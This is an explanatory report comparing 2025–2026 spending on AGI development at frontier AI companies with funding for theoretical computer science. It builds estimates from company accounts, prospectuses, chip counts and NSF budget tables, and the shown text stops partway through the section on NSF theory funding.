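# How much money and labour go into artificial general intelligence, compared with theoretical computer science and AI safety

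## What counts as AGI research, theoretical computer science and investment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. Several large companies are trying to build it. Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of computation, including which problems a computer can solve, how many steps a solution needs, which codes resist attack and what a program means. AI safety work aims mainly to prevent harm from AI systems. Companies do not keep a separate account for AGI, and estimates of the money and labour that go into each of the three depend heavily on what one counts.

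AGI and theoretical computer science are awkward to compare because AGI is a goal and theoretical computer science is an academic field. Their research methods also differ. Theoretical computer science can establish a result by proof, without running a program. For example, suppose a program can sort a list only by comparing two items at a time. A list of n items can arrive in n! different orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1). Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders, and 2ᵏ must be at least n!. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so sorting them takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, however fast the computer is.

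AGI developers mostly choose a design, buy chips and data, train the system and measure the results. They expected this to be expensive, and it is. In *The OpenAI Mission*, OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever gave the need "to raise more capital" as a particular reason for the company's new legal structure. A ratio of dollars therefore compares a field that spends heavily on computers with one that spends mainly on people's time. The ratio may be accurate and still be a poor guide to where the talent is or where the knowledge comes from.

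### Definitions of AGI and the budgets they imply

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can replace human intelligence in essentially any operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Many other definitions have appeared since then.

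OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Many kinds of spending could count as AGI research under this definition. Economically valuable work includes law, programming and accountancy, so collecting training data from professionals could count. The definition doesn't exclude physical work such as nursing or warehouse work, so robotics could count too. Software that lets a model act for hours without supervision could also be included, since the definition requires autonomy.

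Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities from a standard psychological model of human intelligence, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term storage of new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and specialised economic know-how. A budget based on their definition would include research on memory and reasoning, but not robotics or tuning a model for tax lawyers. Work on autonomous agents is harder to place because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, the definition's structure excludes autonomous agency, but the definition does not specify whether performance on request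 is enough.

The framework that Burnell and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind also has ten parts and leads to a third budget. It includes social cognition, and it lists motor movements under "generation", so some robotics counts as AGI research again. Burnell and colleagues also want to test the whole system with its built-in tools rather than the bare model, and on that view the engineers who connect a model to a browser are doing AGI work too.

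The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report by The Information that the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI partly in dollars. Besides superior performance at most commercially valuable work, it required a system able to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. Read literally, this definition would count sales work as part of the AGI effort. The software developer Willison (2026), who followed the clause through the companies' successive statements, interpreted new terms of April 2026 as ending it, because payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone.

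These definitions differ on robotics, agents and professional know-how, but they all cover the biggest item, the training of general-purpose models. The cost of that training can't be split between skills, because a single run makes a model better at arithmetic, contract law and conversation together. So even a careful definition of AGI will not by itself identify a sum of money. It is more practical to draw the boundary around organisations and types of spending.

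### Three boundaries for AGI investment

The narrow boundary includes only projects that present themselves as AGI research. For a long time this was the natural choice. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, recounts that AI began with a thinking machine as its ultimate goal and that the early ambitious projects failed. Most of the field turned to narrower problems, while a small community kept the original aim and set up its own society, journal and conference. Funding on today's scale was only hypothetical for this community. At the 2009 conference, researchers asked 21 attendees to imagine $100 billion of funding (a typo made it $1 billion for some), and the attendees moved their forecasts by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

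Two surveys tried to list every AGI project. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched the AGI community's journal and conference proceedings, earlier technical surveys and the web, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the search in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, adding Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers publish code. They found 72 active projects in 37 countries, counting a project as active if there had been any public sign of work on it in the previous three years.

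The number of self-described AGI projects barely changed between 2017 and 2020. The apparent growth of 60% came almost entirely from a wider search. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the wider search to 2017, the count for that year rose from 45 to 70. The 2017 methods alone would have found 46 projects in 2020.

The field was also small. Of the 72 projects, 39 were based at least partly in private companies and 15 at least partly in universities. Fitzgerald and colleagues put 30 of them in the lowest size band, about five full-time people or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only four were large, meaning about fifty people or more: DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne. Adding up the lower and upper limits of the size bands for the other 68 gives between 370 and 1,000 people, but this is a rough estimate because the bands also reflect publications and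 funding. The surveys do not give budget totals.

Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that used only deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, used to build today's language models) unless the project expressly said that it was trying to build AGI. This rule had a large effect on which projects they counted. They reasoned, sensibly, that there were too many deep learning projects to survey one by one, and that these would have vastly outnumbered the rest. They also looked for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter and found none, and they classed Google Brain, which has since merged with DeepMind, as mainly narrow AI. Finally, they excluded 39 projects that advertised some connection with AGI but showed little sign of working on it, and suspected that some of them used the term to attract attention.

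Since then, the technique that the survey treated as background has become the main way companies pursue AGI, and use of the label has spread with it. The advocacy website Keep the Future Human collects statements by company heads. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta describes general intelligence as the company's long-term vision, Elon Musk gives "a good AGI" as the overarching goal of xAI, and the Chinese developer Zhipu names AGI as its destination. The site also has an entry for Alibaba, where the survey had found nothing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic dislikes the term and speaks instead of "powerful AI", by which he means something many people would call AGI. The narrow boundary is now mostly of historical use, because a strict test of self-description would include a hobbyist's GitHub page and could exclude Anthropic, one of the largest developers in the world.

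The middle boundary is the research spending of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Research spending is a year's research and development expenses, including staff and the computing used for experiments, data generation and training. It excludes marketing and inference, which is running a finished model to answer customers' requests. This boundary depends on what a company does, so it includes Anthropic regardless of the terms Anthropic uses to describe its work.

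It includes work with little bearing on general intelligence, such as making a chatbot's tone more agreeable, and leaves out AGI research in universities and small firms. The first error is probably larger. It is also hard to measure in practice. OpenAI's accounts come fairly close, but Google and Meta also do research on advertising, phones and headsets, so someone has to estimate how much of their research is on frontier AI.

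The wide boundary covers all AI investment, including chips, data centres, their power supply, and start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Most of this money goes on buildings and hardware. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research organisation that tracks the industry, puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Such a data centre may train new models or only run existing ones for customers. The wide figure is a fair measure of how much investors are betting on AI as an industry, but only an upper limit on spending on AGI research.

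### Three matching boundaries for theory

Theoretical computer science has clearer boundaries than AGI research, but it too can be defined narrowly or broadly. The narrowest definition covers algorithms and complexity, which means designing efficient methods and proving, as in the sorting argument above, what no method can do. A middle definition covers all the foundations of computing, adding the theory of cryptography, logic and semantics (the mathematics of what programs mean), and usually the theoretical parts of machine learning and quantum computing. The broadest definition covers all academic computer science, including people who build operating systems, study how people use screens, or train neural networks.

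| Width | AGI side | Theory side |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Projects that call themselves AGI research | Algorithms and complexity |
| Middle | Research spending of frontier AI companies | All foundations of computing |
| Wide | All AI investment | All academic computer science |

The widest boundary for theory includes much work that is not theory, and some of it is AI. It would count a professor who trains language models on a public grant as a theorist, which is nearly absurd in a comparison with AI research unless one subtracts her grant first. Theory can also be counted as AGI research. When a frontier company employs a mathematician to prove theorems about learning algorithms, her salary is part of the company's research spending and so adds to the AGI total. Public budgets do not solve the problem, since the programme headings in the US National Science Foundation's budget do not exactly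 match any of the three boundaries.

Mixing the rows makes it easy to get whatever ratio one wants. Dividing all AI investment by the grants for algorithms and complexity gives an enormous ratio, while dividing the budgets of self-described AGI projects by that of all academic computer science gives a tiny one. The middle row seems the fairest single pairing, because both sides count a year of research by people who do that research for a living. The other two rows are still worth calculating to see how much the answer depends on the choice of row.

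### Five quantities that people call investment

Even with the boundary fixed, "investment" can mean several things. Suppose a company spends $8 billion in one year on researchers and on computing for experiments and training. This is its annual research spending. It also builds a one-gigawatt data centre at Epoch AI's typical price of $38 billion. This is capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets, whatever their later use. To help pay for all this, it sells new shares amounting to 5% of the company for $20 billion, which is funds raised. The sale implies a valuation of $400 billion for the whole company (20 ÷ 0.05), though nobody has paid that amount. Finally, the company signs a contract to rent $100 billion of computing over ten years, which is a multi-year commitment. A journalist could report any of these five amounts as the company's investment in AI without inventing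 a number, and the largest is fifty times the smallest.

Only the $8 billion is comparable with a year of university research. Adding the figures together is a worse mistake than choosing the wrong one, because they overlap. The $20 billion from shareholders pays for some of the research and building, and the rented computing will appear as research spending or inference costs in later years.

Spending figures also overlap between companies. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. That would be $50 billion a year over five years or $25 billion a year over ten, and an unknown part of it will go on answering ChatGPT users. Adding OpenAI's payments to Microsoft's capital expenditure would count many of the same machines twice, because that expenditure includes the servers Microsoft has to buy to supply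 the services.

Finally, annualising a quarter's spending means multiplying it by four, which overstates the past year's total if spending is growing. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, "close to $40 billion on an annualized basis", up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI also finds that this spending grows fourfold each year. If that growth was smooth, spending rose by a factor of about 1.41 each quarter, and the three preceding quarters, counting backwards, came to roughly $7.1 billion, $5 billion and $3.5 billion. Anthropic would then have spent about $26 billion over the four quarters, a third less than the annualised figure, and some of that paid for inference.

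## Estimating what companies spend on developing AGI

Estimating the middle boundary, the research spending of frontier AI companies, requires a figure for each company in the same year. The best year is 2025, the latest for which figures cover all twelve months at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the estimate for these two companies comes from financial accounts. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the best guide is the number of chips they use.

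### OpenAI's accounts

A share prospectus is the best source for a private company's costs, because the company is legally liable for errors in it. OpenAI hasn't published one. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 and will probably list by early 2027. For now, the most detailed figures come from documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and TechSpot summarised.

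| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Cost of revenue (mainly serving users) | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Total operating costs (revenue plus loss) | 12.48 | 33.99 |

Research made up 56% of OpenAI's costs in 2025, and research spending exceeded revenue in both years. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI spent $34bn on AI last year, says Financial Times* (2026) relays nearly the same figures, $34 billion in total and about $19 billion for research. The agreement is reassuring, though both accounts may be based on the same documents.

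Microsoft, which rents computers to OpenAI, received $10.59 billion of the $19.18 billion. Press reports put OpenAI's total cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If all the research money that went to Microsoft paid for computing, $5.4 billion of the bill remains for serving users and for research on other companies' machines. That is less than the $7.5 billion cost of revenue, so the leaked accounts and the press reports are at least compatible.

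The other $8.59 billion of research spending has to cover researchers' pay, data and any computing from other suppliers. Some of it was probably not paid in cash. TechCentral.ie puts the operating loss at only $8 billion, excluding accounting changes and share-based compensation (pay in company shares). That would mean about $13 billion of the $20.92 billion loss was not cash, and part of that presumably went to researchers. But TechSpot reaches a loss of about $8 billion by a different subtraction, so the non-cash amount is uncertain. Pay in shares still belongs in an estimate of research effort, because OpenAI would otherwise have had to pay its researchers in money.

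### Reconciling the 2024 accounts with Epoch AI's estimate

Before these documents came out, Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. It based this on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024. These listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute that was "amortized", or spread over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which would make the full research bill for 2024 $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion.

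OpenAI's accounts list $7.81 billion for research, $2.81 billion more than Epoch AI's figure. Most of the difference should be staff pay, because Epoch AI counted only computing. If the accounts also spread the cost of research computing over two years, they include about $4 billion for computing and $3.81 billion for everything else. In either case, computing made up between half and two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending.

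Epoch AI's estimate fits the accounts less closely for inference. The cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, against Epoch AI's $1.8 billion before rounding. The gap may arise partly because cost of revenue usually includes items such as payment fees and customer support, and partly because the investor documents could only project the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI had found some support for its estimate in the margin it implied, since spending $1.8 billion on inference to earn $3.7 billion of revenue gives a plausible margin of about 50%. The accounts imply 28% after all costs of revenue. The gap matters for OpenAI's profits but hardly affects an estimate of research spending, for which the earlier figure holds up well.

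### Prospectuses from Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its draft prospectus, became public on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each on November 18. Computing is by far its largest cost. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers.

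Only part of the rest is research. Anthropic runs its computers as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Tom's Hardware therefore subtracted the serving cost and an upper estimate of $640 million for free users, leaving at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The same subtraction for the first half of 2025 leaves $1.20 billion out of $2.33 billion, or 51%.

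Subtracting known non-research costs from Anthropic's total costs gives an upper limit on its research spending, including salaries. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion, so its costs were $16.98 billion. Serving customers, partner fees and marketing took 34% of revenue, or about $5.5 billion. The remaining $11.4 billion covered research, administration and perhaps some sales staff. Research spending was therefore between $5.9 billion and $11.4 billion, probably in the upper part of that range because the lower figure excludes salaries.

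Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the whole of 2025 at $7.3 billion. Epoch AI had earlier compiled a fuller breakdown from press reports, and it made the same breakdown for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
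|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |

For Anthropic, this means $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for inference and $2.9 billion for everything else. The two computing items add up to $6.8 billion, only 7% below the figure in the prospectus. The estimate was based on revenue of $4.5 billion, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* gives $4.6 billion. Since the press reports were accurate on these figures, it seems safe to use their split.

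Anthropic spent about $5.9 billion on research in 2025, according to a central estimate. This takes 60% of the prospectus total of $7.3 billion, or $4.4 billion, and adds half of the $2.9 billion for staff and other costs. The 60% is research's share in the press figures (4.1 ÷ 6.8), and the half is a guess. The low estimate, $3.7 billion, uses the 51% share from early 2025 and excludes staff and other costs. The high estimate, $7.7 billion, uses the 66% share from 2026 and includes all of those costs.

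The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are far smaller. At the same rate for a full year, they would spend about $190 million and $370 million on research compute, respectively. If all their staff are counted as researchers, which overstates the total, the two together spend about $0.8 billion a year on research. Alibaba and ByteDance are much larger, but their AI research is part of a retail and cloud group and a social media group, respectively. DeepSeek and Moonshot have not had to publish a prospectus. Any figure for Chinese developers as a whole is therefore mostly guesswork.

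### Final training runs and the rest of research compute

News reports about the cost of AI often give the cost of training a single model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows that this figure leaves out most of the cost of research. Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas on small models, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases.

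Denain and Wu divided the cost of each company's final runs by its spending on research compute. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the denominator came from the prospectuses. For the numerator, they took the models that each company released in a period starting one quarter later, since a developer pays for a model some months before the public sees it. They estimated how many arithmetic operations each model's training needed and converted these into money:

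cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. At 25% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the low end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o, then takes 11.2 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour.

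Neither the utilisation nor the price is known exactly, so Denain and Wu drew both at random 50,000 times from plausible ranges and looked at the spread of results. For ordinary training the utilisation ranged from 15% to 35%, and the price from $1.50 to $3. (They give two different ranges for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error: 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The exact percentages deserve some caution for that reason alone.)

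The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's earlier work and depends mainly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used to train it than about the number of computing operations, so it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the hourly price per chip. The low values of 40,000 chips, 90 days and $1.50 an hour give $130 million, and the high values of 100,000 chips, 165 days and $3 an hour give $1.19 billion. The geometric mean is about $390 million, most of the roughly $500 million that Epoch AI estimates for all of OpenAI's final training runs in that period.

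| | Research compute | Share in final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but this is an underestimate because Denain and Wu could not also remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the denominator. Z.ai's denominator covers only the fees it paid to outside suppliers, so its true share may be smaller. Still, only very large errors would turn any of these shares into a majority.

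OpenAI's research spending in 2024 was about sixteen times the cost of its final training runs (7.81 ÷ 0.48), so adding up published training costs will miss more than nine-tenths of AGI spending.

Companies behind the frontier may spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what works and skip the experiments. MiniMax fits this idea. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, and they rightly draw no firm conclusion from three companies. But copying is a reason not to treat a Chinese developer's accounts as the cost of reaching the frontier, since the companies that got there first paid some of that cost.

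### Bounding Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Company filings are less useful for the other three large developers. Google DeepMind's British company must file annual accounts in the UK, but these cover only that legal entity. They may exclude researchers whom Google employs in California and chips that Alphabet owns centrally. The accounts therefore give a minimum for DeepMind's costs, which is probably well below the actual total.

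Segment reports, in which a listed company divides its results by line of business, err in the opposite direction. They group AGI development with other activities, so they give only upper limits that are too high to be of much use. Alphabet reports shared AI research, including the development of its general models, with corporate overheads such as legal costs. Meta reports its apps as one segment and its headsets as another, so research on language models is grouped with Instagram and advertising. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents data centres to other AI companies.

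Counting chips gives a tighter estimate. Epoch AI converts each developer's computing power into the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would have the same peak speed. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that this includes all the computing a developer uses, whoever owns it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably 1 million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

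A simple check supports the figure for OpenAI. The company had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. If growth was smooth, it averaged about 0.9 million over the year. Dividing the reported cloud bill of $16 billion by 0.9 million chips and the 8,760 hours in a year gives about $2 per chip-hour, which Epoch AI calls the general industry price.

Google's spending on AGI is harder to estimate because DeepMind shares computing with Google's other businesses. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which about 4 million were running. Google says roughly half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommending videos. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind and the products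 built on its models use slightly under half of the computing that was running, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

Meta owned about 2.3 million. According to outside estimates, about half of these were used for frontier AI in mid-2025 and half for the systems that choose posts and advertisements, but Meta has since moved strongly towards frontier AI. Epoch AI thinks Meta's frontier laboratory still had less computing power than OpenAI, so 1.7 million is a reasonable upper limit for the laboratory's share.

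We estimate research spending at DeepMind, Meta and xAI from their chip counts, using the average spending per chip at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research in 2025 and had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, or $11.3 billion per million. Anthropic spent $5.9 billion, by our central estimate, and had about 1 million, or $5.9 billion per million. The average of the two rates is $8.6 billion per million. At that rate, DeepMind spent $16.3 billion on research in 2025, Meta $9.9 billion (counting only half its chips, or 1.15 million) and xAI $5.6 billion.

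This method assumes that the three companies divide their computing between research and customers, and pay their researchers, roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Google and Meta own most of their chips and don't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so the method overstates their costs. But it also understates the costs of companies whose chip counts grew more slowly than OpenAI's, which quadrupled during 2025, because they had more chips running early in the year for the same year-end total. It is hard to say which error is larger.

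### Why capital expenditure is the wrong figure

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to the Financial Times's count after their first-quarter results. The figure comes from the companies' own public plans, but it doesn't measure spending on AGI research, and most of it is for things not closely related to that research.

Much of the money buys machines that serve customers. An Amazon data centre may host both a bank's website and a language model, and some of Amazon's capital expenditure buys warehouses. Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the working total at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%, and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta perhaps another 15%, which makes 35% to 45% for all five. The range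 is wide because nobody knows how long new chips wait to be installed. If the delay is three months, the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents running, and if it is six months, about 12 million.

The rest probably runs open models, smaller developers' models, recommendation systems, and AI for images or biology. Epoch AI leaves out the machines that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including these could add as much as five percentage points, but they do inference, so they don't belong in a research total.

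The $725 billion also buys equipment that companies will use for years, whereas annual research spending should count only one year's use. Suppose that frontier developers used half of everything the $725 billion buys, that 60% of their use was research, and that the equipment lasted five years. The research share would be $217.5 billion in total, or $43.5 billion a year. Even this estimate treats warehouses as AI equipment, and much of it overlaps with the rent that OpenAI and Anthropic pay. Contracts for future computing would also overstate annual spending if counted all at once. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at about $900.9 billion, more than a hundred times its computing bill for 2025.

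Capital expenditure may become a better guide in a few years. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing, and their computing quadruples each year while the world's total triples. Their share rises by a third each year and reaches about 80% within five years. At that point most new AI data centres would be used by one of the two companies. But much of that use would still be inference, and a data centre's price would still cover several years of use.

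### Research on AGI and research on products

Frontier companies spend some of their research budgets on work that isn't aimed at general intelligence. OpenAI's 2024 models, for example, included Sora Turbo, which makes short videos. TechCentral.ie reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later urged staff to put the chatbot and business tools first, and OpenAI shut Sora down. Someone might reasonably conclude that the company is now doing product development and that only a small part of the $19.18 billion relates to AGI.

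However, the most profitable product may also be the route to AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means getting AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A prospectus is partly a sales document, and Mowshowitz is a commentator with strong views on the subject, but the claim helps explain the spending. A model that writes software well is worth a lot to a bank and can also write the code for Anthropic's next experiment, so the money spent training it serves both purposes.

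A stronger objection is that little of this is fundamental research. In research statistics, fundamental (or basic) research seeks new knowledge without a particular use in mind, while development applies existing knowledge to make something better. A company that trains the same kind of model again with more data and chips is doing development. The figures for 2024 give this view some support. OpenAI's own category of research compute came to about $2 billion on Epoch AI's assumption, about a quarter of the $7.81 billion research budget, and much of that presumably went to improving the next model rather than understanding intelligence.

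These categories are unclear, however, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training, as Epoch AI points out. The quarter also leaves out scientists' salaries. If about 90% of research compute goes on something other than the final runs, as Denain and Wu found, then much of it goes on finding out what works, which is closer to research than repeating a known method. Most of this work is still aimed at a practical use, so it isn't basic research in the statistical sense.

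The objection is probably right about fundamental research, but it doesn't change the total much, because a comparison of efforts to develop AGI should include development. It does affect the comparison with theoretical computer science, nearly all of which is fundamental research. Comparing only fundamental research would mean cutting the AGI total by three-quarters or more, based on a fraction that nobody has measured.

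### An annual total for 2025

The low, central and high totals below are in billions of dollars and cover research spending in 2025.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10.6 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.7 | 16.3 | 28.3 |
| Meta | 3.3 | 9.9 | 19.2 |
| xAI | 2.0 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Chinese developers | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Total | 23.9 | 57.7 | 88.1 |

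The low total counts only computing. For OpenAI, it includes only the research payments to Microsoft, and for Anthropic, 51% of the computing bill. For three other companies, it applies Anthropic's low rate of $3.7 billion per million H100-equivalents to the following amounts: 1 million for DeepMind (half of what remains after subtracting the share used by Google's cloud business), 0.9 million for Meta (half of its chips, after allowing for some that were not yet running) and 0.55 million for xAI (the two Memphis data centres alone). The Chinese figure is the research compute of MiniMax and Z.ai. This total is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out researchers' pay.

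The central total includes pay. It uses OpenAI's accounts and the Anthropic estimate based on the 60% share and half of staff and other costs. For DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it applies the average rate of $8.6 billion per million H100-equivalents to 1.9 million, 1.15 million and 0.65 million H100-equivalents respectively. For China, it adds staff costs at MiniMax and Z.ai but still leaves out every larger developer.

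The high total assumes that DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose spending is estimated from their chips, spend at OpenAI's rate of $11.3 billion per million H100-equivalents. The chip counts used are 2.5 million H100-equivalents for DeepMind, which is half of all that Google owned, 1.7 million for Meta and 0.7 million for xAI. The high total also includes $5 billion for Chinese developers without separate accounts, which is a guess. All three totals count all of the frontier companies' spending on AI research as AGI development, and they leave out universities and small firms.

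OpenAI and Anthropic together account for $25.1 billion of the central total. Most of the rest, $31.8 billion, depends on chip estimates that Epoch AI calls tentative. Google DeepMind's spending is the most uncertain. Its low and high estimates differ by $24.6 billion, which is more than OpenAI's entire research budget. A published figure for DeepMind's costs would improve the total more than any refinement of the other assumptions.

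Spending in 2026 will be much higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If 66% of that goes to research, as in 2025 (10.59 ÷ 16), OpenAI's research compute alone will cost $33 billion. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year and, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic's total for the year will be about $29 billion, and the same 66% research share would be $19 billion. If everything else stays at its central 2025 level, including pay at these two companies and all spending by the others, the total for 2026 will be about $95 billion. Other spending is unlikely to have stayed flat, so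 the true figure is probably above $100 billion.

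## Estimating what is spent on theoretical computer science

Nobody publishes accounts for theoretical computer science. Most theorists work in universities, which pay their salaries, while research grants pay for their students, junior colleagues, travel and summer salaries. Only the grants are well documented publicly, so an estimate has to start with them and add the university salaries.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is the best place to begin. The Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories in North America, says the NSF provides 78% of federal support for basic computer science research in universities. The NSF's published budget shows which part of it includes theory, but not how much theory receives.

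### The NSF's computing budget by division

The NSF pays for computing research mainly through its Computer and Information Science and Engineering directorate (CISE). The NSF document *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)* breaks down CISE's budget for fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023).

| Division | $ million | Share | What it funds |
|---|---|---|---|
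| Computing and Communication Foundations | 200.10 | 19% | Algorithms, complexity, information theory, programming languages, software and hardware design, quantum computing |
| Computer and Network Systems | 245.62 | 24% | Networks, computer systems, cybersecurity |
| Information and Intelligent Systems | 217.69 | 21% | AI, data science, human-centred computing |
| Information Technology Research | 123.30 | 12% | Cross-cutting work, including AI, semiconductors and wireless |
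| Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure | 249.19 | 24% | Supercomputers and data systems for all the sciences |
| Total | 1,035.90 | 100% | |

Theory belongs mostly to the first division, which gets about a fifth of the money. But that division also funds work on software testing, computing hardware design and how sensor networks pass on information. Of its $200.10 million, it spent $12.70 million on education and $1.60 million on infrastructure, which leaves $185.80 million for all these kinds of research. The $200.10 million is therefore an upper limit on what the division's core programmes spend on theory, and the true amount is probably well below it.

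The NSF also funds some theory outside the division, so this figure isn't a ceiling on its total spending on theory. A cryptographer can apply to the cybersecurity programme, to which the computing directorate gave $75 million in 2023, and someone proving theorems about neural networks may hold a grant from the mathematics division. The NSF probably spends much less on theory funded in these ways than on the software and hardware research inside the division.

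By fiscal 2025 the directorate's total budget had fallen 10%, to $932.72 million, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The request breaks this total down into research, education and infrastructure, but not by division. If the foundations division kept its 19% share, it had about $180 million in 2025.

### Isolating algorithms and complexity

The division's Algorithmic Foundations programme fits theory much more closely. It supports new algorithms with rigorous analysis, and proofs about how hard a problem is for any algorithm. Its scope includes cryptography, game theory and machine learning, but every project must advance the theoretical study of algorithms. This matches almost exactly the narrow definition of theory as algorithms and complexity.

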